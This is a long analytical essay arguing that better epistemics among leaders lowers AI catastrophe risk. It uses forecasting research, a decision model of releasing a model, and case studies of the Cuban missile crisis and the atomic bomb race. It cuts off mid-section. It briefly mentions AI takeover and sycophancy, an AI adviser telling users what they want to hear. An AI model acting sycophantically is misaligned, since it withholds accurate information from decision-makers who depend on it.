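# Epistemic Security as a Way to Lower AI Catastrophe Risk

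## The argument that better reasoning lowers the risk

Epistemic security means protecting the processes by which a society produces, shares and uses reliable information to make decisions. Most researchers who use the term study disinformation, public distrust and the handling of emergencies. People in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, make a narrower argument. A small number of people in governments and AI companies will face high-stakes decisions, and they may decide badly because they believe false things. Improving their epistemics, meaning how well a person or group forms accurate beliefs from the available evidence, should therefore make an AI catastrophe less likely. An AI catastrophe is a global-scale loss of life or human control caused by AI systems or their misuse. It is existential if humanity cannot recover.

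### From public information to leaders' judgement

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defined a society's epistemic security as its ability to avert threats to the processes that produce, distribute and assess reliable information. Seger and colleagues had in mind problems such as pandemics and climate change, which a democracy can address only if many people act together on roughly the same facts. The pressures they list include an attention economy in which truth competes with whatever catches the eye, insular communities that reject challenges to their views, and technologies that make it harder to judge how far to trust a source.

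*Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), a report that the British think tank Demos produced with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, gives a newer definition of epistemic security as "a society's collective ability to yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information". In September 2025, Demos and CETaS gathered 30 experts to construct and analyse four hypothetical crises, according to *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026). In one of them, hostile states spend months eroding confidence in British banks with exaggerated but plausible reports. Small, real thefts from accounts then come to light and look like proof of a cover-up. Faked videos of trusted financial figures spread, withdrawals overwhelm the banking apps, and when one bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, the public takes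 this as confirmation that the system is failing. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2019, when customers pulled money out of Metro Bank after false rumours spread on WhatsApp. The bank was solvent, but the rumours had some basis in its falling share price.

The experts mapped all four crises and found seven kinds of intervention that helped in each, including local news, media literacy, digital signatures on content and government contingency planning. Such exercises can show how a chain of events might unfold, but not how often it would. Seger reports that similar workshops anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and events resembling the 2024 Southport riots, which is encouraging, though this is the organisers' assessment of their own work.

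None of this concerns an AI catastrophe directly. *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) comes closer. It argues that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising. A population could be as well informed as its grandparents were and still fall short, because its mistakes now do more harm. This argument doesn't require present conditions to be dire or threats to public knowledge to grow much worse. The AI safety argument has the same structure but concerns a few leaders rather than a whole population.

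### Reliable systems, poor decisions

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sorts the open problems of machine learning (ML) safety into four groups. Robustness research aims to build systems that withstand attacks and rare events, monitoring research aims to detect hazards, and alignment research aims to give systems goals that match human values. The fourth group, systemic safety, covers the surrounding conditions that affect how people handle a system, and it includes a short section on the judgement of political leaders and military command centres.

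Hendrycks and colleagues begin with nuclear weapons, which were technically dependable but became especially unsafe during the Cold War, when misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls. They feared that AI would repeat the pattern. Militaries were already adapting it for weapons, and the most pivotal decisions come in crises, when events move quickly and nobody is sure what is happening. Reliable AI systems will not keep anyone safe if the institutions that steer them decide badly.

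They proposed two kinds of tool. A forecasting system would assign probabilities to events over the coming months or years, and might read more sources than a human forecaster, and read them faster. Researchers could test it by giving it only data available before a historical turning point. An advisory system would look for crucial considerations, the questions and facts that nobody involved has thought to raise, and would supply comparable past cases, base rates and neglected options.

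The nuclear comparison is good evidence that misjudgement can make a dependable technology dangerous, but not that software would have corrected the misjudgements. Hendrycks and colleagues called their approach speculative, and noted that leaders might rely too much on a good tool or take larger risks because they felt better informed. Users can guard against this only if they know when to trust the tool and when to override it, so calibration and honesty both matter. A tool is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that it rains after 70% of the forecasts that give a 70% chance of rain. An honest AI system asserts only what it believes to be true, though it may still be wrong. Truthfulness is harder to achieve, because a truthful system must avoid stating falsehoods even when it believes them.

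A year later Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, fitted the argument into the general theory of accidents. Safety engineers often break down the risk from a hazard as

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability,

where the multiplication signs mark interaction and are not literal arithmetic. The owner of a chemical plant can use milder chemicals, build far from towns, or give the workers protective clothing. But accident investigators have learned to distrust the search for a single root cause, since failures in complex organisations grow out of many conditions that feed on one another. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore asked AI researchers to consider diffuse factors as well, conditions that affect safety without fixing any one way of failing. Safety culture is one, competitive pressure another. Their list also has "leadership epistemics", by which they mean the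 awareness, prudence or wisdom of leaders, or the quality of an organisation's collective intelligence.

On this account, a researcher who improves leaders' judgement doesn't have to say which accident the improvement will prevent. This fits how accidents happen, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because almost any useful tool improves somebody's judgement a little. Hendrycks and Mazeika do describe some ways that better judgement could lower the risk. It makes conflict between states less likely, and with it the rush to turn AI into weapons. It offsets the damage that misinformation and highly persuasive AI systems could do to human rationality. They also say it helps when the stakes are high, passions are inflamed and there is very little time, and cite the Cuban missile crisis as an example.

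They did not rate the idea especially highly. Their appendix scores twelve research problems from one to three dots on importance, meaning how much risk substantial progress would remove. Nine problems get three dots. Machine learning for improving epistemics gets two for importance, three for neglect and two for tractability. They also called the area tentative because it might bring capabilities externalities, which are unintended gains in general AI capability from work meant for safety.

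### The argument applied to one paper

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* ends with a questionnaire that researchers can use to explain how their work relates to existential risk. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) filled it in for Autocast, a dataset of 6,707 questions from public forecasting tournaments, in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*. The dataset includes a news archive sorted by date, so that a model can be given only the news a human forecaster could have read at the time.

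Their answers follow the founding papers closely. Automated forecasts could settle matters of fact that influence policy, and legislatures, regulators and company managers could all use them. This would lower the risk of conflict and therefore of weaponised AI. The form also asks for a future scenario in which the research prevents a sudden, large-scale loss of life. The one-sentence reply is that advanced forecasting would help political leaders avoid precarious moments that could start a large-scale conflict. It omits the steps between the forecast and the avoided war. Somebody has to show the leader the forecast, and the leader has to believe it and prefer the safer course.

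Zou and colleagues looked more closely at the limits of forecasting. Tournaments refine the odds of events that people already consider somewhat likely, between about 5% and 95%. A leader may gain far more from learning about a danger that nobody had listed, one that most people implicitly give a one-in-ten-million chance while a few argue that it is closer to one in ten.

The usual scoring also does little to separate good forecasts of rare disasters from bad ones. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. If a catastrophe has a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who says 1% can expect a score of 0.0099, and one who says that it cannot happen can expect 0.0100. Telling the two apart with any confidence would take well over a thousand independent questions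 of this kind. Leaders who consult forecasters with excellent records may therefore have almost no evidence of how well those forecasters judge catastrophes.

They also worry about how people will interpret and use the forecasts. A leader told that an event has a 3% chance of happening may assume it won't happen, and a figure from a machine may increase a user's confidence more than their knowledge. People can also use the uncertainty of forecasts as a reason to wait for better ones, and miss the period when prevention is easiest.

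### Unforced errors

Lukas Finnveden makes a far stronger claim in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), a post for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from humans, comes from "unforced errors", a tennis term for mistakes the opponent did nothing to cause. He reasons that a vast majority of powerful people do not want AI to take over, but that many of them underestimate the danger. If he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it, his own probability of a takeover would fall by more than half. He says much the same of human extinction, and strongly suspects that the majority who do not want it could stop the few who might cause it.

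The estimate is Finnveden's "personal take", as he calls the post, and isn't based on a survey of leaders or a model of their decisions. It is also his estimate of how much lower the risk would be if he learned that people will be well calibrated, which differs from the effect of making them well calibrated. A world where leaders judge AI risk accurately probably also has competent institutions and clear evidence of danger. Both lower the risk by themselves, so some of the halving is due to them. The estimate also doesn't cover how much any given project would improve leaders' calibration, which somebody choosing a project needs to know.

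He gives reasons to doubt that the problem will solve itself as AI improves. Political and self-serving incentives distort beliefs today, and better tools will not remove those incentives. People with poor methods of inquiry have trouble recognising good ones, so bad epistemics can perpetuate themselves. People may also gladly commit to a truth-seeking method while they assume it will prove them right, then turn against it once they learn it will not. He most wants people at the leading AI companies and in governments to be well informed.

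Finnveden's claim differs noticeably from the two-dot rating Hendrycks and Mazeika gave in 2022, partly because they were rating a research area and he was imagining complete success. The rest of the difference depends on what "unforced" means. A leader makes an unforced error only if accurate beliefs would have led to a different choice.

### Five steps from information to outcome

For better information to prevent a catastrophe, five things have to happen:

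1. Somebody produces accurate information.
2. It reaches the decision-maker.
3. The decision-maker believes it.
4. It changes the decision.
5. The changed decision changes the outcome.

Even if each step in a five-step chain has an 80% chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones have, the whole chain has only about a one in three chance of succeeding (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

The founding papers are mostly about producing information. Two of the Demos proposals, digital signatures and local newspapers, affect whether information reaches people and whether they believe it. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* also emphasizes belief, arguing that good information is easier than ever to make accessible but that recipients must also be sensitive to it. Finnveden treats "appropriate trust" in what AI systems discover as a separate field of work, no less important than making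 the systems smarter. Sycophancy, an AI adviser's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can keep accurate information from reaching the person who needs it, even when the system could have supplied it.

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing. It is zero if no possible answer would change the choice, however accurate or alarming the answer is.

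### A release decision in numbers

Take a developer that has finished a model and must decide whether to release it. A safe release gains 5 units, an unsafe one loses 100, and holding the model back yields nothing. Of models like this one, 4% are unsafe. With no further information, release has an expected value of

0.96 × 5 − 0.04 × 100 = 0.8.

That is better than nothing, so the developer releases the model and runs a 4% risk. By the same calculation, release is worthwhile if the probability that the model is unsafe is below 5/105, or about 4.8%.

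Now suppose that a safety test exists. It flags 80% of unsafe models and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models the results look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Safe | 96 | 864 | 960 |
| Total | 128 | 872 | 1,000 |

Of the 128 flagged models, 32 (25%) are unsafe and the other 96 are false alarms. Releasing a flagged model has an expected value of 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 100 = −21.25, so the developer holds back all of them and releases the rest. The only unsafe models released are the 8 that the test missed, so the risk falls from 4% to 0.8%. The expected value per model rises from 0.8 to 3.52. The difference, 2.72, is the value of the information and the most that the developer should pay for the test.

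A fivefold reduction is a good result for one decision but less reassuring over a series of them. Over ten models, the chance of at least one unsafe release is still about 8%, compared with 34% without the test. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue more generally that no failure rate is acceptable for an existential risk, because humanity cannot tolerate even one such failure.

If managers ignore half the flags, because they are tired of false alarms or a launch date is near, another 16 unsafe models in every 1,000 are released. The risk rises to 2.4%, and the test lowers it by only half as much, even though the test itself hasn't changed.

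A mistaken starting belief can do more damage than that. Suppose the developer thinks only 0.4% of such models are unsafe, a tenth of the true share. A flag then raises its estimate to about 3%, which is still under the 4.8% limit, so it releases the flagged models along with all the others. Any developer whose initial estimate is below about 0.6% will do the same. The risk stays at 4% even though the test works and the developer reasons correctly from the result. Finnveden describes a similar situation, in which powerful people do not want the bad outcome but start with too low an estimate of its probability.

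The same rule supports what Zou and colleagues wrote about neglected dangers. Lowering the estimated probability that a model is unsafe from 4% to 3% is of no value to the developer, who releases it either way, but raising the estimate from one in ten million to one in ten reverses the decision.

So far the developer has borne the whole loss. Suppose instead that it bears only 10 of the 100 and the public bears the rest. Releasing a flagged model now has an expected value, for the developer, of 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 10 = 1.25. The developer therefore releases the model, even though it knows that one flagged model in four is unsafe. Its beliefs are accurate, but the information has no value to it because it doesn't change the decision, and the risk stays at 4%. With these numbers, the developer would have to bear more than 15 of the 100 before a flag could stop a release. Hendrycks and colleagues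 give a real example in their introduction, where they blame competitive pressure for the unsafe design of Boeing's 737 MAX and for the two crashes that killed 346 people. On their account, the company took shortcuts and pressured its inspectors. A better forecast probably wouldn't have changed what the same managers did. Legal liability might have, or inspectors with the power to refuse approval, because then the information would have gone to somebody with a reason to act on it.

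Accurate information can even raise the risk. Suppose 6% of models are unsafe and the developer again bears the full loss. Without a test, it releases nothing because the expected payoff, 0.94 × 5 − 0.06 × 100, is negative, so the risk is zero. With the test, it can release the unflagged models at a profit, but 1.2% of all its models are then both unsafe and released. The test raises the expected payoff for the developer and, by the developer's own accounting, for the world, but it also raises the chance of disaster.

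The argument for better reasoning therefore holds only when a decision-maker has a false belief that makes a dangerous choice look acceptable, and would choose differently once that belief was corrected. Developers should have more reason to act on a correction about takeover than about an ordinary accident, because they would suffer with everyone else, but competition weakens that reason. A developer that thinks a rival will cause the same loss with 90% probability, whether or not it holds back itself, will calculate that holding back avoids only 10% of the expected loss. It then releases the flagged model for the same reason as the developer that could pass its losses on to the public.

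## The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

The crisis that Hendrycks and Mazeika cite began with misjudgements in both Moscow and Washington. In May 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to ship nuclear missiles to Cuba in secret. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's communist government from an American invasion and to make up for the Soviet Union's shortage of missiles that could reach the United States. American analysts thought he wouldn't take the risk. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missiles on 14 October, and President John F. Kennedy and his advisers spent the next two weeks deciding whether to bomb, invade or blockade Cuba. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to take the missiles home. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

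### The September estimate and McCone's dissent

The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a special estimate dated 19 September, gave the collective view of the American intelligence agencies. Analysts believed that the Soviets were sending arms mainly to protect Castro, and that Moscow understood an offensive base might provoke the invasion it wanted to deter. The analysts saw that medium-range missiles would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage. But they called such a deployment incompatible with Soviet practice to date, and thought even a submarine base was more likely.

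They were right that the missiles would provoke the United States, but wrong to assume that Khrushchev saw this too. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of the scholarship by Morgan (2023), reports that his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had told him the missiles would cause a political explosion in America. Khrushchev didn't consult his intelligence analysts or his assistant Oleg Troyanovsky, who had grown up in the United States and expected a hostile reaction. He therefore had an accurate forecast four months before Washington produced its inaccurate one, but he went ahead anyway.

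John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with his own analysts. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) traces his warnings from 10 August onwards, including at two meetings with Kennedy on 22 and 23 August. McCone argued that Khrushchev knew he was behind in nuclear missiles and would try to catch up. When a U-2 found Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba on 29 August, most officials saw them as the same equipment that Moscow had sent to other client states. McCone thought the Soviets meant to use them to stop American planes from seeing something else.

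Kennedy's advisers had reasons to discount McCone's warnings. He was a conservative Republican in a Democratic administration, and he followed his August warning by proposing a fake provocation at the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. He then left to get married and cabled his doubts from his honeymoon on the French Riviera. War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* describes a similar problem with Kenneth Keating, a Republican senator who claimed in public that there were missile sites on the island but wouldn't help McCone with the details. Keating's partisanship made many in the cabinet more sceptical.

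McCone's success is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. Holland notes that the Soviets installed the anti-aircraft missiles to defend the nuclear missiles from air attack, and that Khrushchev believed camouflage would hide the nuclear missiles from the U-2s. McCone had therefore reached the right conclusion from a partly wrong premise. If the president had trusted him more in August, he would have been better informed about the missiles, but he might also have taken the Guantánamo proposal more seriously.

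### Five weeks of restricted flights

A wrong estimate needn't have done much harm if U-2s had kept up their flights over Cuba, because photographs could have corrected it. Until September, the planes flew over all of Cuba about twice a month. But on 30 August a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and on about 9 September another was lost over China. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, feared that a shootdown over Cuba would set off an international outcry and demands at home for an invasion. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, suspected that some in the CIA and the military wanted such an incident. At a meeting on 10 September, Rusk and Bundy persuaded the CIA to replace its one remaining flight that month with four shorter ones, which would stay off the coast or fly briefly over central and eastern Cuba.

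The CIA usually cancelled a mission if the forecast showed more than 25% cloud cover, so the four flights took until 7 October, longer than anyone had intended. None covered the west of Cuba, where recognisable missile equipment had reached the San Cristóbal area on 17 or 18 September.

Holland shows that officials also made it harder for other evidence to circulate. On 1 September Kennedy ordered tight control of the news about anti-aircraft missiles. His order made official a CIA practice of leaving raw reports on the build-up out of its wider publications unless photo interpreters had confirmed them. After 10 September the interpreters had few useful photographs for confirming reports. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, has published drafts of a post-mortem in which CIA staff argued that the ban on publishing unconfirmed reports prolonged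 disbelief until the last moment. They thought that without the ban, an item in late September might have changed some minds.

In a report dated 7 September, a Cuban agent had described secret work near San Cristóbal that seemed to involve missiles. Two refugees described large missiles heading west from Havana. CIA officers thought the reports fitted together but worried that the White House would dismiss them as the work of a politicised agency, so they asked the newer Defense Intelligence Agency to request a reconnaissance flight. On 4 October McCone, back in Washington, confronted officials with a map of the areas that no plane had photographed for more than a month. On 9 October Kennedy approved a single pass over western Cuba. Major Richard Heyser flew it on 14 October and took 928 photographs in six minutes. Interpreters found the missiles in them the next day.

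### Six days in secret

Kennedy saw the evidence on 16 October and did not announce it until 22 October. He and most of the group he assembled, the executive committee (ExComm), first considered an air strike. By the end of the week they had settled on a naval blockade. According to Morgan, the main reasons were that an air strike would miss some missiles, kill many Russians and leave no room for diplomacy. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, the head of Tactical Air Command, confirmed to Kennedy that even a large strike would destroy only 90 to 95% of the missiles. That would have left two to four of the 36 medium-range missiles the Soviets sent, each designed for a one-megaton warhead.

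The six days gave Kennedy some better information, but mostly they gave him more time to think. Sweeney's figure helped, but he gave it as a final check, after opinion had already shifted. The other objections to an air strike rested on things the advisers could have known on the first morning. The six days let them consider those objections before Congress, the press and Khrushchev knew that the missiles had been found.

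The sociologist David Gibson, whose study of the recorded meetings Morgan summarises, gives a less flattering account of how Kennedy's advisers used the delay. Nobody could show that a blockade alone would make Khrushchev remove the missiles. To reach agreement, the advisers had to stop discussing some of the risks, such as having to bomb missiles that had become operational while they waited. Gibson thinks they adjusted their arguments to what they knew Kennedy wanted. If so, the delay helped mainly because it gave the president time to change his mind.

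### What the Americans did not know

The American Scholar's *Nuclear Folly*, a review of Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis, reports that the CIA believed there were about 4,000 Soviet troops and technicians in Cuba. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) put the number at almost 43,000.

Those forces also had tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms meant for use against an invasion. The Archive counts 98 warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. Morgan counts 104 because he includes six for another type of coastal missile. American intelligence never detected any of these warheads. Analysts saw Luna launchers in photographs from 25 October and knew they could fire nuclear or conventional rounds, but discounted the possibility that nuclear rounds were in Cuba. They mistook the nuclear cruise missiles for a conventional coastal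 weapon. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned of the warheads from Soviet veterans at a conference in Havana in 1992.

Historians disagree about whether the local commander, General Issa Pliyev, could have used nuclear weapons without asking Moscow. Soviet officials drafted an order on 8 September that would have let him do so if the Americans attacked and he lost contact with Moscow, but the defence minister never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, later said that commanders had received the same authority orally. The Archive's researchers conclude that Soviet forces would in all likelihood have fired the weapons at an American landing. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Sergey Radchenko, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, says he thinks Pliyev probably never had the authority. He notes that Moscow explicitly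 forbade nuclear use on 22 October, a ban it repeated on 27 October. However, Pliyev's forces had the physical means to fire the weapons.

Four Soviet submarines each carried one nuclear torpedo. The one aboard B-59 had a yield of 10 kilotons, according to the passage from Plokhy's book in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Folly* (2021). On 27 October, American ships and aircraft hunted B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. The US government had sent the Soviet government a description of the signals, but Morgan finds no evidence that it reached the captains.

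What happened aboard is uncertain. The best-known version comes from Vadim Orlov, the head of B-59's radio intercept unit, who gave it to Mozgovoi (2002) for *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. In Orlov's version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that they would sink them all, then consulted two other officers, one of them Vasily Arkhipov, and decided to surface. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, placed the danger after B-59 had surfaced. In his account, reported by the National Security Archive (2022), aircraft fire and searchlights convinced Savitsky that war had begun, and he called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer was blocking the narrow stairway, and before Savitsky could get down it, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and called him back, so the order never reached the torpedo officer.

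Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed that exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public statement, in 1997, he avoided discussing a nuclear launch or his own part in preventing one. Radchenko calls the story contradictory oral history and cites another historian's judgement that the chance of a nuclear war starting this way was "exceedingly small".

### If the September estimate had been right

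An accurate estimate on 19 September would have come too late to keep the missiles out of Cuba, since the first had arrived ten days earlier. It could most plausibly have changed the decision to restrict the flights.

On 9 October a CIA officer put the odds of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six. Suppose that losing the plane costs *L*, that finding the missiles early is worth *G*, and that a flight will find them if they are there. If *p* is the probability that they are, a flight is worthwhile when

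*p* × *G* > *L*/6.

Officials who considered a shootdown as bad as a late discovery (*L* = *G*) should have flown if they put the chance of missiles above about 17%. For them, an estimate of 30% instead of 5% would have reversed the decision. Officials who considered a late discovery five times as bad as a shootdown should have flown at anything above about 3%, so even a fairly confident "unlikely" was no reason to stop flying. The September estimate did harm partly because it was wrong and partly because people treated an unlikely event as one they didn't need to check for.

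Flights over the west could have found the missiles almost four weeks sooner. The historian Raymond Garthoff has argued that discovery a week or two earlier in October would have made no difference. Holland replies that a delay was the greater danger, because if the Americans had found the missiles a week or ten days later, they would have judged some of them ready to fire. The Soviet missile commander reported that he could launch from all 24 of his launchers on 27 October. Discovery on 15 October left 12 days before then. Discovery on 18 September would have left 39 days, and discovery on 25 October would have left two.

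Garthoff's argument also doesn't cover what would have happened if the missiles had been found in September. The first nuclear warheads reached Cuba on 4 October. If Kennedy had found the missiles on 18 September and again taken about a week to choose a blockade, he could have imposed it before any warheads arrived. But he might have chosen an air strike instead. Its advocates would have had a better case, because with the sites half-built and no warheads in Cuba, a strike would have carried less risk of nuclear retaliation.

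### If Washington had known about the tactical warheads

If American leaders had known that the warheads existed, an invasion would have looked much worse to them. Kristensen and Norris judge in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that the Soviets would most likely have used short-range nuclear weapons against one. McNamara, who was shocked to hear of these weapons thirty years later, would probably not have planned a landing as before. But knowing the warheads' locations would have made an early air strike more attractive, because American bombers could have tried to destroy them before Soviet troops dispersed them. Kennedy repeatedly asked where the warheads for the medium-range missiles were. The CIA never gave him a definite answer, and its analysts eventually settled on the wrong site, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*.

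Intelligence agencies often learn that a weapon exists before they find it. Learning only that there were tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba would probably have encouraged restraint, while learning their locations as well might have hastened a strike. Neither discovery would have changed what Kennedy did on 22 October, since he had chosen the blockade without knowing about these weapons. The information would have mattered mainly if Khrushchev had refused to withdraw and Kennedy had turned to the invasion his forces were preparing.

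Knowing about the tactical warheads might also have made the settlement harder to reach. Khrushchev's promise of 28 October covered the weapons that the Americans called offensive, and Soviet leaders at first planned to leave the tactical warheads in Cuba. An American president who knew about them would surely have demanded their removal too, on a weekend when both men needed a quick agreement. In November, Khrushchev gave in to American pressure to withdraw Soviet bombers, which caused a new quarrel with Castro. But American ignorance could have left Cuba with nuclear weapons. The Soviets considered training Cubans to take over all the remaining weapons, and withdrew the last warheads on 1 December only after Castro's behaviour had convinced them that he was too unpredictable to have them.

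### Restraint and luck on 27 October

On the same day as the B-59 incident, a Soviet battery in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy had said earlier that he would answer a shootdown by attacking the site responsible. He now decided to wait, although none of his advisers could explain why the Soviets had fired just as Khrushchev was offering terms. One of Pliyev's deputies had given the order against Khrushchev's instructions. Kennedy couldn't have learned this from any information then in Washington, but by waiting he avoided retaliating as if Khrushchev had ordered the attack.

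Waiting also helped the Soviets, who used the days of deliberation and blockade to finish preparing their launchers. The delay was worth it because both leaders wanted a way out. Morgan thinks the shootdown and a letter in which Castro urged a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded frightened Khrushchev into closing the deal. Leaders who wanted a war could have used the same time to prepare for it.

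Historians still dispute how close the United States and the Soviet Union came to nuclear war. During the crisis, Kennedy put the chance between one in three and even, and Allison (2022) writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* that nothing historians have found since lowers those odds. According to an account from George Mason University, war was closer than either leader realised because of the Soviet submarine B-59. Radchenko doubts that anyone can estimate the probability of an event that didn't happen.

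The peaceful outcome is weak evidence about how likely war was. Peace had a 50% chance if the risk of war was one in two, and a 99% chance if the risk was one in a hundred, so somebody who began by thinking the two equally plausible should afterwards favour the lower figure by only about two to one. One near miss also gives little evidence about how often better information prevents wars. It can show that a leader may ignore a correct warning, as Khrushchev did, or that officials who trust a forecast may stop collecting the evidence that would refute it. To find out whether accurate beliefs make leaders safer on the whole, historians would also need cases in which leaders learned the truth and made the dangerous choice anyway.

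## The German bomb, the missile gap and a model of AI races

The American atomic bomb project is close to such a case. The scientists who called for it believed they were racing Nazi Germany. By the end of 1944 the officials in charge had good evidence that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one before the war ended, but they carried on. In the late 1950s the United States raced to build long-range missiles against the Soviet Union, which had also hardly started. Knowing the truth about the rival was a reason to slow down in both races, but it may be a reason to hurry when rivals are close. A simple mathematical model of AI races shows why.

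### Germany's decision in 1942

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in the winter of 1938–39, and physicists in several countries soon realised it might make a bomb possible. Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and other refugees from the Nazis urged the American government to act. They knew little about German work, but assumed German physicists had noticed the same possibility. On 9 October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt approved a serious atomic programme. It grew into the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of American GDP in 1944.

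The assumption was about right at first. The historian Mark Walker judges that the American and German projects were comparable until the summer of 1942. By then German Army Ordnance had decided that uranium research couldn't affect the outcome of the war, and had handed it to a civilian research council. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, met the physicists in search of new weapons. Werner Heisenberg, who led the research, was sceptical, and Germany dropped the idea of a bomb, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Speer's later recollection that preparing for production would have taken at least two years, even with full support. Research on reactors continued, but Heisenberg recalled no order to build a weapon.

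That same month Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned in a memo that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about German work, and the memo asked for some. He seems to have been sincere, though the warning also helped his case for a faster American programme.

The Americans' belief that they were in a race with Germany became false only after they had acted on it. Better intelligence could not have prevented their decision of October 1941, because a perfect spy in Berlin would have reported that the Germans were at about the same stage. In July 1942 the spy would have reported a German decision that was only weeks old and that Speer could still have reversed.

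The Germans also made this choice because they thought it very unlikely that anyone would build a bomb in time to use it in the war. In September 1941 Heisenberg visited the physicist Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen and told him that atomic bombs were feasible and that Germans were working on them. Walker thinks Heisenberg hoped to find out how far the Americans had got. If the Germans had learned in 1942 how much the Americans were about to spend, Speer might have decided differently. Nobody can know, but American secrecy may have helped keep Germany out of the race.

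### Carrying on without a rival

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The British had an informant in German scientific publishing, could easily account for Heisenberg's movements, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) dates the discovery to the summer of 1943. It adds that British scientists made little effort to alert their American colleagues, who didn't accept what they heard.

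General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely but couldn't treat the matter as settled. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress in February that the United States was probably in a race, and in June he told some of the same people that it had been in one. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an Allied mission that searched German laboratories behind the advancing troops, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't get one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have had doubts until the spring of 1945, when the mission had seized the German scientists and their materials.

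The information therefore reached Groves, and he largely believed it, but it didn't change his decision, partly because he had set such a high standard of proof. If a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a hundred times worse for the Allies than paying for the project, the project was worth continuing at any probability above 1%. Groves could have put the chance at 5%, called it unlikely and continued. Reports that nobody had found a German factory would probably not have lowered his estimate below 1%, since a well-hidden factory would have led to the same reports.

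Officials had also begun to consider other uses for the bomb. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they were considering Japan rather than Germany as the target. In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat recalled a dinner at the Los Alamos laboratory in March 1944 at which Groves said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. News about Germany was irrelevant to anyone who wanted the bomb to use against Japan or to threaten Moscow.

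Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He seems to have been the only scientist who left for this reason. When he asked others why they had stayed, they most often said they wanted to see whether the calculations were correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his departure couldn't prompt anyone else to reconsider.

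*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Einstein's remark, printed in Newsweek in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. That may well be true of Einstein in 1939, but by 1944 thousands of people had jobs, plans and reputations tied to the project, and they continued despite information that might have kept them from starting.

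### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In November the Gaither Report, by a panel of experts advising President Dwight Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". American planners feared that the Soviets would soon have enough ICBMs to destroy most of the American bomber fleet on the ground, leaving the United States little to retaliate with. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to draw the money.

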